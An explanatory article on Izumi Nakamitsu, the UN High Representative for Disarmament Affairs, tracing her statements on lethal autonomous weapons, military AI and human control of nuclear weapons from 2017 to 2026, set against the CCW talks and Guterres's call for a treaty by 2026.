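# Izumi Nakamitsu on Autonomous Weapons and Military AI as UN High Representative for Disarmament

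## Who is Izumi Nakamitsu, and what can the UN's disarmament chief do?

Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese UN official, has been Under-Secretary-General and High Representative for Disarmament Affairs since 1 May 2017. The holder of this post heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that works on arms control. Most of the job concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and small arms. During Nakamitsu's tenure, states have also given regular attention to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and then to other military uses of artificial intelligence. Nakamitsu speaks for the UN on both.

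Secretary-General António Guterres announced Nakamitsu's appointment on 29 March 2017 (The Japan Times, 2017). *Izumi Nakamitsu*, a biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the job began on 1 May. Some other biographies mistakenly give the announcement date as the start date. Nakamitsu succeeded Kim Won-soo of South Korea.

Nakamitsu joined the UN in 1989 and worked for its refugee agency in the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq. Nakamitsu later spent some years at a democracy institute in Stockholm and as a professor in Tokyo, then six years in the UN's peacekeeping department, and ran the UN Development Programme's crisis response unit from 2014. None of these jobs were in disarmament. In a 2017 UN News interview, *"Disarmament matters in times of crisis," stresses new High Representative*, Nakamitsu said, "I'm new to disarmament," and the goal for the first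 100 days was to learn the subject. Nakamitsu has now held the post for more than nine and a half years. No earlier head of the office or its forerunners, going back to 1982, stayed much beyond five years.

### The post

The job in its present form dates from 2007, when Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed replacing the Department for Disarmament Affairs with an office whose head would have direct access to the Secretary-General. Ban was responding to the failure of a 2005 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to deadlock in the UN's main disarmament negotiating body in Geneva, not to AI. The United Nations (2007) reported that the General Assembly backed the plan without a vote. Ban hoped this access would help the new High Representative build political will, so public advocacy was part of the role from the start.

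The Secretary-General issued the formal job description a year later in a bulletin, the United Nations' *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008). The High Representative runs UNODA, advises the Secretary-General, represents the Secretary-General "as required", provides analysis, does "appropriate advocacy work" and is the contact point between the Secretariat and governments. The only accountability the bulletin mentions is to the Secretary-General.

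UNODA's staff mostly support the conferences and expert groups where states discuss weapons, help the Secretary-General with assessments, and give technical help to governments that ask for it. The office's duties under the bulletin also include identifying "emerging issues" and making recommendations about them to the Secretary-General. This is probably the clearest basis for Nakamitsu's work on AI, which the bulletin does not mention.

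Under this job description, the High Representative cannot vote, propose treaty text or bind a state. Governments do those things, and the High Representative can only advise and persuade them. For example, when the nuclear powers boycotted the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, Nakamitsu would not criticise them, telling UN News that taking part was each state's own decision and that "there is nothing we can say about it". In the same answer, Nakamitsu said that the Secretariat had been advising the participating states to write a treaty that the absent ones could join later.

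In that interview, Nakamitsu described the role as building bridges between states so that they could "find their own solutions". In another early interview, with the newspaper The Yomiuri Shimbun, Nakamitsu spoke of supporting states' discussions "quietly", according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *disarmament affairs* (2017). The High Representative must serve every government neutrally, including those that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, but also has a duty to campaign for disarmament. The tension between these duties helps explain much of the careful wording in Nakamitsu's statements.

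### Where the statements are made

The main forum for LAWS is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans lasers designed to blind people. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and since 2017 they have met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which consists of government delegations rather than independent scientists.

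The CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision by objecting. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition that wants a treaty, counted 66 of the 128 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. That slight majority is not enough if any party objects.

The expert group's mandate shows how this rule affects language. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that the group had to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. The word "instrument" is deliberately open. It could mean a legally binding agreement, such as a new protocol, or a political declaration that obliges nobody. States that disagreed completely about the goal could therefore work on the same draft, which delegates call the rolling text. They did so over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and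 2026, by the chair's count in a United Nations transcript, with many informal consultations in between.

Nakamitsu's part in these meetings is small and usually comes at the start. The second session of 2026 is typical. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours and then asked the secretariat to play a video message from Nakamitsu, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. The rest of the session was for the delegations. The parties also set their own calendar. At their 2025 annual meeting, they fixed the dates of the expert group's 2026 sessions and of the Review Conference, the larger meeting in November 2026 that would consider the group's results. The annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025), a newsletter from a feminist disarmament group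 that follows the talks.

The General Assembly in New York is different because it can vote, and no single state has a veto. All UN member states belong to it, and its First Committee handles disarmament and international security. Its resolutions do not oblige states to give up a weapon, but the Assembly can use them to request a report from the Secretary-General, order consultations or start treaty negotiations. The nuclear ban treaty began that way, but the states that mattered most, those with nuclear weapons, stayed away. On LAWS the Assembly has so far used the milder options. Its resolution 79/62 led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, at which in den Bosch thanked UNODA for the chance to brief delegates on the Geneva talks (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

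Nakamitsu addresses the First Committee as a senior official, not as a delegate. In October 2017, five months into the job, Nakamitsu gave remarks there in an exchange on what new technologies meant for disarmament, according to a UNODA listing (2017).

The Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a veto, and can make decisions that bind all states. Nakamitsu briefs the Council but has no part in its decisions. Most of these briefings have little to do with AI. The two in UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025), which covers February to early September 2025, were both about resolution 2118, on Syria's chemical weapons.

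Only two of the 33 entries on that list have titles that point to autonomous weapons. One is Nakamitsu's video message to the expert group in March, and the other is a speech by Nakamitsu's deputy, Adedeji Ebo, who opened the New York consultations in May. Titles are a crude measure, since a speech on nuclear weapons can contain a paragraph on AI. Still, Nakamitsu's remarks on military AI are a small part of a large output. UNODA's online archive contains 567 statements from 2017 to 2025, a period that includes a few months before Nakamitsu arrived.

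### Two terms without an agreed meaning

States have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS. UN News (2025) describes them broadly as weapons, such as advanced drones, that select targets and apply force without human instruction. A treaty would need a more precise definition, because the definition decides which weapons the treaty covers. A broad one might cover the guns navies already have that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. One limited to machines that choose their own missions would cover almost nothing that an army is likely to buy.

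The timing of the human decision also matters. Suppose an officer approves an area, a time window and a type of target, and two hours later the weapon finds and hits a particular vehicle. One government will say that a human made the decision and the machine carried it out, while another will say that no human chose that vehicle.

The same disagreement arises over "human control", the requirement that people, not machines, decide on the use of force. Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control", while the expert group's draft used "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice between these phrases as secondary. The organisation wanted weapons that inherently lack such control to be illegal. It complained that the draft told states to preserve human control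 but did not clearly prohibit weapons without it.

Türkiye's delegation took nearly the opposite view in the expert group. It said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and should not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. According to a United Nations transcript, it also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. Russia and the United States have also argued that existing law is enough.

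So two governments can both endorse human control and mean quite different things. Almost no delegation will object when Nakamitsu says that humans must retain control over the use of force. Her statement is more informative if she also says whether she wants a prohibition, a binding treaty, or only further discussion.

### Whose position is it?

Nakamitsu answers to the Secretary-General and serves 193 governments, and so rarely speaks in a purely personal capacity. Nakamitsu's statements mix the Secretary-General's position, a summary of what states think, and personal emphasis, often within one paragraph. The wording usually gives some clue to which is which.

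Guterres's position is the easiest to spot because he has stated it so often in nearly the same words. In May 2025 he called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026, according to the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*. When Nakamitsu uses that phrase or deadline in a speech, she is passing on the Secretary-General's position. She often names him as the source. Howard (2018), in *Sean Howard Speaks with the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs*, quotes her as saying that "the Secretary-General is really calling on Member States" to resume their disarmament discussions.

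Summaries of states' views often use words of quantity, such as "many", "growing" or "widespread". For example, Guterres's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, which the General Assembly had requested, found "widespread concern" about the weapons and "widespread recognition" that human control is essential, as quoted in Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. Those phrases describe what governments told the UN. The call for a treaty by 2026 in the same report is Guterres's own, so the report is not evidence that states had agreed to one.

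Nakamitsu's own emphasis is harder to isolate. Her use of the first person is a clue, as is a theme that recurs in her speeches but isn't prominent in Guterres's. Neither is proof, since several people in the office may well have worked on an Under-Secretary-General's text, even one written in the first person.

In a 2017 UN News interview, Nakamitsu was asked about UNODA's work beyond nuclear weapons. She turned to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, which she introduced as "The area I'm very interested in, and the Secretary-General is keen on". She was expressing a personal interest and reporting Guterres's, and she credited him with the label "frontier issues". She then moved from fact to advocacy, saying that governments "are now addressing these concerns at the expert level" but that the work "must also be accelerated and intensified", and that the new issues should become a top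 priority for states. That push can reasonably be read as her own, though it fits Guterres's agenda so closely that the two can't be told apart. She did not call for a ban or a treaty in this passage, though a reader who knew Guterres's later statements might assume she did.

### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of early December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. A tenth secret straw poll on 30 November produced no winner, according to the Associated Press story *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (ABC News, 2026). Some diplomats speculated that a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker. Nakamitsu is one of many officials at that rank.

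Neither the UN nor Nakamitsu appears to have announced anything about her future. The post does not end with the Secretary-General's term, and a new Secretary-General may not replace her quickly. Guterres took over in January 2017 and kept Ban's appointee, Kim, in place until Nakamitsu arrived in May. The policy may not last as long as the post, because the call to ban weapons that kill without human control is Guterres's position, not a decision of the member states, and his successor could soften or drop it.

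## How did Nakamitsu's position on autonomous weapons develop from 2017 to 2025?

In 2017, Nakamitsu asked governments to keep discussing autonomous weapons and took no position on what the discussions should produce. By the autumn of 2024, she was openly hoping for a binding treaty but doubted that states would finish one by Guterres's deadline. Guterres had made the demand for a treaty, and she usually attributed it to him. Her emphasis on human control over the use of force changed much less.

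### 2017 to 2019: talks and human control

One of Nakamitsu's earliest texts on autonomous weapons is a two-page foreword to *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a collection of expert essays from UNODA (2017). It came out in November 2017, the month of the expert group's first session. Nakamitsu wrote that there was "no technical barrier" to deploying such weapons, and that autonomous systems were already used in limited settings such as the open sea. Nakamitsu asked who would be accountable for what the weapons did, and whether people were comfortable with "outsourcing life and death decisions to machines". Nakamitsu also worried that the weapons would make it easier to resort to force and would attract armed groups.

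After those warnings, Nakamitsu made only a mild request of states. She hoped the coming talks would let them "further build understanding, exchange views and explore areas of normative convergence". The foreword does not favour a ban, a treaty or a political declaration. This fitted the stage the talks had reached. Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the group, wrote in the same volume that the immediate aims were to understand the technology and agree on concepts, and left policy options for later.

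Nakamitsu described an "emergent consensus" among states that decisions on selecting and engaging targets "should not be entirely delegated to machines". The word "entirely" makes this principle easy to accept, since it would arguably permit a weapon whose operator had approved only an area and a type of target.

Guterres launched his disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future*, on 24 May 2018. In it, he conceded that new technology might make some weapons more accurate and reduce civilian harm. But he wrote that machines were still far from making the judgments that humanitarian law requires, such as telling civilians from combatants or weighing likely civilian deaths against the military gain (United Nations, 2019). He noted that a growing number of states wanted a preventive ban and others thought existing law was enough, but all sides seemed to accept human oversight as a minimum.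 He asked states to agree quickly on limits to autonomy in weapons. Until then, he thought it prudent for them not to develop or buy weapons of doubtful legality.

Guterres also promised to support new measures to keep humans in control of force at all times, including "political or legally binding arrangements". That left room for a non-binding declaration. He was firmer in his launch speech, mentioning only "legally binding arrangements" in the extract published by the New Zealand news site Scoop.

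When Nakamitsu explained this pledge to outside audiences, she left out the words about legal form. The first example is a December 2018 interview with the Journal of International Affairs, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security* (2019). Asked whether an algorithm-driven arms race was close, Nakamitsu replied that the Secretary-General had "taken a very strong position" in favour of a ban, that several states and many researchers and campaigners shared it, and that there were "of course other views". She did not add her own. She was more definite about human control, on which she saw "certainly an emerging consensus". This is a slightly stronger agreement than the one described in the foreword, because maintaining human control requires more than not delegating everything.

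Nakamitsu sent her *Video Message to the Open Symposium for Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) to Tokyo on 19 February. Most of it introduces the disarmament agenda to a Japanese audience that wanted regulation. She reported that Guterres had told a technology conference the previous November that weapons able to take lives at their own discretion should be banned. She then praised the expert group for producing ten possible guiding principles in 2018. She herself asked states to start from what they already agreed on, above all "the need to retain human control over the use of force", and to work out how to proceed.

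Nakamitsu spoke the body of the message in English and the closing lines in Japanese, where her wording was a little stronger. She said in Japanese that we must stop fast-moving technologies such as AI from ending up in autonomous killing weapons and harming the security of people and states. This was the closest she came in the message to supporting a prohibition in her own voice, though she did not say whether it should be done by treaty.

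### Guterres sets a date

Guterres explicitly called for a treaty by a set date in the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), a policy brief dated 3 July that he wrote for the following year's Summit of the Future. As quoted by Stop Killer Robots, he recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument to prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems". The ban would cover only those that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General's Policy Brief*, a summary by a digital-policy project. The instrument would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

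So 2026 was the date for finishing negotiations. The confusion probably comes from accounts that mention starting and finishing together. Human Rights Watch (2024), for example, urged governments to heed Guterres's call "to open negotiations", and correctly gave 2026 as his date for concluding a treaty. In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly asked governments to "launch negotiations" and to "conclude such negotiations by 2026", but gave no separate date for the launch (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

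Later in 2023, the CCW's parties set a different timetable. They told their expert group to agree on elements of an instrument "preferably before the end of 2025", as Stop Killer Robots noted, but left the instrument's legal status open. Even if the group had met that target, states would then have had to negotiate a treaty within about a year.

The wording of Guterres's demand also leaves some doubt about what the treaty would ban. Read literally, it covers only weapons that both lack human control and cannot be used lawfully. Many states had a wider ban in mind, covering weapons that meet either condition. Guterres probably meant that too, since he had often said that machines should not have the power to kill.

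### Nakamitsu in spring 2024

Nakamitsu sent a video message to a regional conference in Freetown, Sierra Leone, on 17 April 2024, according to UNODA's page *High Representative Nakamitsu's video remarks* (2024). Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that the West African states there adopted a communiqué calling for "urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument". The communiqué states the position of those governments, and Nakamitsu's video message to the conference doesn't make it hers.

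In an interview with the Japanese broadcaster NHK that spring, Nakamitsu voiced alarm about AI weapons, which she expected to fundamentally change how wars are planned and fought. She said that militarily powerful states were competing over the technology and wanted an advantage in the talks, and she warned that terrorists could use it. English-language coverage of the interview attributed the call for a treaty by 2026 to Guterres, so it shows Nakamitsu's urgency more clearly than her view of the treaty.

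### What states told the Secretary-General

Meanwhile, Nakamitsu's office, UNODA, was collecting governments' views. The General Assembly had adopted resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023, according to Inter Press Service. The resolution asked Guterres to gather views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems the weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force. UNODA wrote to governments on 1 February 2024 and closed the main collection on 25 May. The resulting United Nations report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), A/79/88, came out in August.

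Its annexes list 44 replies from member states or groups of them, one from Palestine and one from the European Union. Another 29 came from the ICRC and civil society. Some governments replied jointly, so more states took part than there were replies from states, and Arms Control Today puts the total at 73. It also cites a Stop Killer Robots analysis of 58 submissions from states or groups, which may include late replies that UNODA posted online.

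The states agreed that international law applies in full to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for the weapons' effects. Many also supported the two-tier approach, which would ban systems that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. They listed similar elements of human control, such as enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to switch the weapon off.

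They disagreed about whether to put any of this in a new treaty, and even about which weapons were under discussion. Some wanted to drop the word "lethal", because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. Several wanted to exclude air and missile defence systems that armed forces have used for decades.

The state-by-state replies are in the annex, but the report's summary hardly ever names a country. It uses phrases such as "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed", which make it hard to tell how much weight an objection carries. Stop Killer Robots counted 47 states that favoured some prohibition or regulation. The states that opposed a treaty or were undecided included China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, several of which are among those whose participation would matter most.

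In his conclusions, Guterres repeated the demand for a treaty by 2026 and called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed". He went further than most of the governments that had written to him, since the summary attributes support for a ban on systems designed to target humans to "several" states, not "many". Guterres also asked CCW parties to complete the expert group's work as soon as possible, and other states to attend as observers and consider joining the convention. He suggested that the General Assembly hold informal consultations.

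### Objections to a treaty

The most common objection was that existing humanitarian law was enough. Several states pointed out that a weapon that cannot comply with that law is already illegal. If so, a treaty banning unlawful weapons would add little, and its main effect would come from its requirements for human control and its rules for weapons that remain legal. A milder objection was that states should first agree on how existing law applies.

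Supporters answered that a treaty would fill gaps, clarify the rules and prevent countries from adopting conflicting national ones. Guterres mostly asserted the need for new rules. He added that states must implement the law they already have, and he reminded CCW parties that they had reaffirmed the need to keep developing the law of war. These points would probably not satisfy a sceptical government.

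Some governments argued that the weapons could have military and humanitarian benefits, because autonomy might improve precision, spare soldiers and avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The summary also included the view that humanitarian concerns alone do not justify restrictions. Guterres had partly answered these arguments in 2018, when he accepted that accuracy might improve but doubted that a machine could make the necessary legal judgments. He did not return to the possible benefits in his 2024 conclusions.

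The summary also includes objections to the timing and the venue. One view was that negotiating rules of behaviour was premature, and another was that the usefulness of a treaty needed more explanation, though the summary contains no complaint about the year 2026 in particular. Several states feared that talks outside the expert group would split the work, and several stressed consensus. Guterres responded by backing the Geneva mandate and encouraging the Assembly to continue, while asking it to stay informed of the work in Geneva.

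Even supporters of a treaty had reservations. Argentina had helped propose a sixth CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, but in its own submission it said that new measures should "neither limit nor deny" states' right to develop and use autonomous technologies. It also wanted political declarations and codes of conduct alongside binding rules. Argentina and a campaign group might both support negotiations and then disagree over most of the text.

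The same arguments came up when the expert group met that August. Arms Control Today reported that India, Israel, Russia and the United States resisted language they considered too restrictive, and the group agreed on very little. Brazil's delegation said the consensus procedure "should not be an excuse to defeat the purpose" of regulating the weapons.

### "Probably not"

Nakamitsu discussed the treaty question much more fully in Envoy Magazine's *Navigating the Future of Warfare*, an undated interview that took place in autumn 2024, judging from the events it mentions. She again credited the 2026 demand to the Secretary-General, but this time she included it among the messages that "we" at the UN were sending. She added that "we hope" to move from general talks to "the negotiation of a legally binding instrument", a more specific goal than the convergence hoped for in 2017 and 2019.

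In arguing for new rules, Nakamitsu also addressed the claim that existing law was enough. She said that armed forces must obey current law, but that there were "gray zones". She supported wider discussions in New York because the Geneva talks focused on humanitarian law and left little time for other dangers. African states, for instance, worried that rebels, terrorists or criminal organisations would get hold of the weapons, and cheaper systems would spread more easily.

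Nakamitsu told the interviewer that Guterres's treaty would "probably not" happen by 2026. She explained that states would first have to give the expert group a mandate to negotiate, which she hoped they would do "before 2026". On this timetable, negotiations would still be at an early stage in 2026. She said that some states were still pushing for the original date and that there was "a general movement" towards a treaty.

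Guterres may have set the deadline to put pressure on governments, so Nakamitsu, who knows the procedure, wasn't necessarily contradicting him by doubting that they would meet it. But it is unusual for someone in her position to be so frank about the prospects of the Secretary-General's own deadline, more than a year before it fell due.

### The 2025 meetings

According to UNODA, Nakamitsu sent the expert group a video message on 3 March 2025, at the start of a five-day session in Geneva. Laura Varella of Reaching Critical Will wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2* (2025) that this session was more hopeful than earlier ones, mainly because of the quality of the debate on human control. Over seven years after Nakamitsu's foreword, delegates were still working out what human control required, although it was the most widely accepted idea in the debate.

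The informal consultations that Guterres had suggested took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. General Assembly resolution 79/62, of 2 December 2024, limited them to considering the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity" with the expert group, as UNODA quotes it. This wording addressed the concern about competing forums and also meant that the consultations would not include negotiations.

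On the first day of the consultations, Nakamitsu spoke at a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and her deputy, Ebo, welcomed the delegates. Guterres kept to the 2026 deadline in *Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). René Holbach of UNODA then introduced A/79/88, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots summarised the non-governmental submissions.

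The remaining sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions in turn. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all spoke after the expert group's chair briefed the meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists only Russia among them again, in the legal session. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that the states with the strongest objections left most of the detailed discussion to others.

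In Geneva in September, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate within the CCW from the chair's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They called the draft unfinished but a "sufficient basis" for negotiations. Nakamitsu had hoped states would start negotiating before 2026, but the 42 needed every other party to agree.

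## What has Nakamitsu said about other military uses of AI and about responsible innovation?

Armed forces also use AI outside weapons, to sort surveillance images, plan supply routes, predict engine failures and advise commanders. The UN groups these uses and autonomous weapons under the term "AI in the military domain". Nakamitsu has asked less of states on the other uses than on autonomous weapons. She has mainly asked them to keep talking, apply existing law and keep nuclear weapons under human control.

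One reason is that much of this software is hard to ban. Some systems recommend targets to an officer, who then decides whether to attack. US forces used one called Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. If an officer approves each strike, that formally meets a rule that humans must decide on the use of force, but the officer may have had only seconds to check the recommendation, or no way of knowing how the software reached it. Governments that worry about this tend to ask for testing, training, legal reviews and careful purchasing, much of which falls to engineers and procurement officials long before a war.

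### Engineers and companies

In his 2018 disarmament agenda, Guterres promised to work with scientists, engineers and industry on "responsible innovation", the idea that people who develop a technology should foresee and reduce its risks to peace and security. UNODA worked on this with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In November 2022 the European Union agreed to fund their joint programme, which held workshops for students and early-career AI practitioners. The programme dealt mainly with the risk that others might divert or misuse civilian research, so it was aimed at people who might never work for an army.

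UNODA later added a series on military uses of AI. UNODA's *Military AI, Peace & Security* describes two webinars and a workshop in 2025, further dialogues in 2026 and a podcast. The workshop was called "Charting the Course for Responsible AI".

All of this is voluntary. UNODA can teach engineers to think about misuse, but it has no authority over their employers. Guterres wrote in 2025 that AI is "inherently repurposeable", which makes oversight difficult, and he urged states to examine carefully the blurring line between civilian and military applications. Nakamitsu repeated that request in an October 2025 speech, attributing it to him and, like him, addressing governments rather than companies.

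### The Secretary-General's 2025 report

On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked Guterres to collect views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" and to list the rules that governments had proposed. UNODA wrote to governments on 12 February 2025 and gave them until 11 April to reply. The resulting United Nations report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78), is dated 5 June 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in a SIPRI survey of the year, calls it the Secretary-General's first report on the subject.

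The annexes contain replies from 31 states and the European Union, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Microsoft was the only company to send views, though the industry supplies much of the technology.

States saw speed and scale as AI's main advantages. They said it could analyse large amounts of intelligence, detect cyberattacks and take over dangerous jobs such as clearing unexploded bombs. Several thought it could help soldiers distinguish civilians from combatants. Some also suggested uses that would help Nakamitsu's office, such as checking whether countries were keeping to arms control agreements.

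Because faster analysis leaves less time to think, states worried that a misreading or technical fault could escalate a crisis before anyone noticed. They mentioned "automation bias", the tendency of poorly trained operators to trust a machine too much, and data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a system learns from. Others worried about dependence on outside suppliers and about AI helping armed groups make biological weapons.

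In the replies, some states preferred a legally binding framework, while others saw no present need for new law. Many stressed human control, but one view was that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research. Several states opposed norms of "responsible" development and use because there was no consensus on the concept.

Guterres's conclusions were milder than those of his 2024 report on autonomous weapons. He accepted that military AI could make operations more accurate and reduce human error. He repeated his moral objection to machines with the power to take lives, but he did not ask for a treaty on military AI as a whole. He recommended that the Assembly take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process". He also encouraged regional measures to build confidence between states, and support to help poorer countries take part.

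The Security Council held its own debate on AI that September. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported that Guterres said there that "innovation must serve humanity". Nakamitsu later said the debate had contributed to "raising awareness" of AI's risks.

### The speech of 16 October 2025

Nakamitsu made her fullest statement on the wider subject of military AI at a UN side event in New York, where the Dutch government was presenting the first report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Commission is an expert body that grew out of the REAIM summits, intergovernmental meetings on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. It had published the report, *Responsible by Design*, on 24 September after 18 months of work, according to its secretariat, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS).

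Nakamitsu began by noting how quickly the subject had grown. In 2023, AI was "still relatively new to many States". At the General Assembly's 2025 general debate, 98 speakers addressed disarmament and international security, and many of them raised AI. As Nakamitsu (2025), in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, told the audience, five of the report's contributions were relevant to the Assembly:

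1. practical guidance for states on the whole life cycle of an AI system, from design to retirement
2. an accessible account of the technology, which helps diplomats and technical experts understand each other
3. "responsibility by design", which means building ethics and legal compliance into a system at every stage
4. guardrails and red lines
5. a proposal for a permanent and inclusive dialogue among states

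Nakamitsu's clearest endorsement in the speech was of the proposal for a permanent dialogue, which she called "especially welcome", pointing out that Guterres had recommended something similar. She said responsibility by design "warrants greater attention from the diplomatic community", which approves of the idea but doesn't commit anyone to a rule.

Nakamitsu called the guardrails "critical" and summarised the red lines, which included a prohibition on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously and the need to prevent AI's integration into nuclear decision-making. Read literally, the first is wider than the ban Guterres had proposed in 2023 and might rule out some of the air defences that several states want to protect. Nakamitsu did not discuss the difference, so the speech is weak evidence that she wanted the wider ban.

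Nakamitsu was even more cautious about the Commission's call for a legally binding instrument to keep "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons" under human control. She "took particular note" of it, which in UN usage signals interest but falls short of support. She then gave Guterres's position that nuclear weapons must remain under human control until states eliminate them, though he had not said that this required a treaty.

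Nakamitsu ended by urging governments to consider which recommendations they could take forward at the UN. Her office requires her to leave that choice to them. She said the report's "real value will be measured by the actions it inspires".

### AI and nuclear weapons

Nearly everyone in this debate says humans should control nuclear weapons, but the proposals differ on what humans would control. The first proposal in the table comes from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, which published its principles as a "Blueprint for Action" (REAIM, 2024).

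| Proposal | What humans would control | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political text that states may join |
| Guterres's report, June 2025 | Any decision on nuclear use | Agreement among nuclear-armed states, legal form left open |
| Global Commission, September 2025 | The decision to authorise use | Legally binding instrument |
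| General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |

If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with a few minutes to respond ordered a launch, this could satisfy a rule that covers only the final order, because a human made the decision. The REAIM wording also covers the information the president relied on, so it would at least raise the question of who had checked the warning.

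The Assembly's resolution also covers the wider system. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Guterres's report mentions that certain nuclear-weapon states had already committed themselves to human control, in almost the same words as the REAIM blueprint, so the vote doesn't mean that all six want machines to make launch decisions. But it suggests that a binding rule would be difficult to negotiate with the countries it is meant for.

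In her October speech, Nakamitsu had asked states to raise the subject in "every available forum", including the review process of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She also wanted officials who work on AI and those who work on nuclear policy to understand the risks where their fields meet.

By April 2026, Nakamitsu seemed to expect less from the treaty review. At a press conference before it opened, she said that the two largest nuclear powers no longer had any bilateral arms control agreement and that the risk of nuclear use, including by mistake, was rising. Asked about emerging technologies, she said that talks on AI in nuclear command and control were under way in Geneva and elsewhere, and that governments knew guardrails were needed. But the review might not deal directly with military AI. This account comes from a Citizen Portal summary that appears to be machine-written, so it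 is more reliable on the topics than on her exact wording.

### Three days in Geneva

Guterres had recommended steps towards a dedicated process, and the Assembly responded with a plan for a three-day meeting. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the First Committee approved the plan on 6 November 2025, along with the nuclear resolution. The full Assembly adopted it in early December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

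According to UNODA, the resolution required Nakamitsu's office to support the meeting and then write a "factual summary" for the First Committee. A factual summary leaves little room for the office's own recommendations. On 2 April 2026, Nakamitsu wrote to academics, civil society and industry about the exchanges, in a letter posted by UNODA (2026).

The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June. The agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) listed a video message from Nakamitsu at the opening and an in-person briefing by her on the last afternoon, when states were to discuss next steps. This was a larger role than she usually has at the expert group on autonomous weapons. However, the agenda's questions for the discussion of next steps were neutral. They were about the "pros and cons" of different formats and how to avoid duplicating other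 talks.

Klare calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Many participants warned that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment and could cause unnecessary civilian deaths. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but agreed only that more talks would be useful.

The United States did not attend. It had argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis published the following month. Russia attended and submitted a working paper. It opposed binding measures but said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers. It also called the REAIM process, to which it had not been invited, "destructive". China supported a new UN process.

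So did most of the states present. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. This is close to the permanent dialogue that Nakamitsu had welcomed in October. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade Russia and the United States to take part, since each would have a veto. It probably would, but the rule would also reproduce the main weakness of the talks on autonomous weapons.

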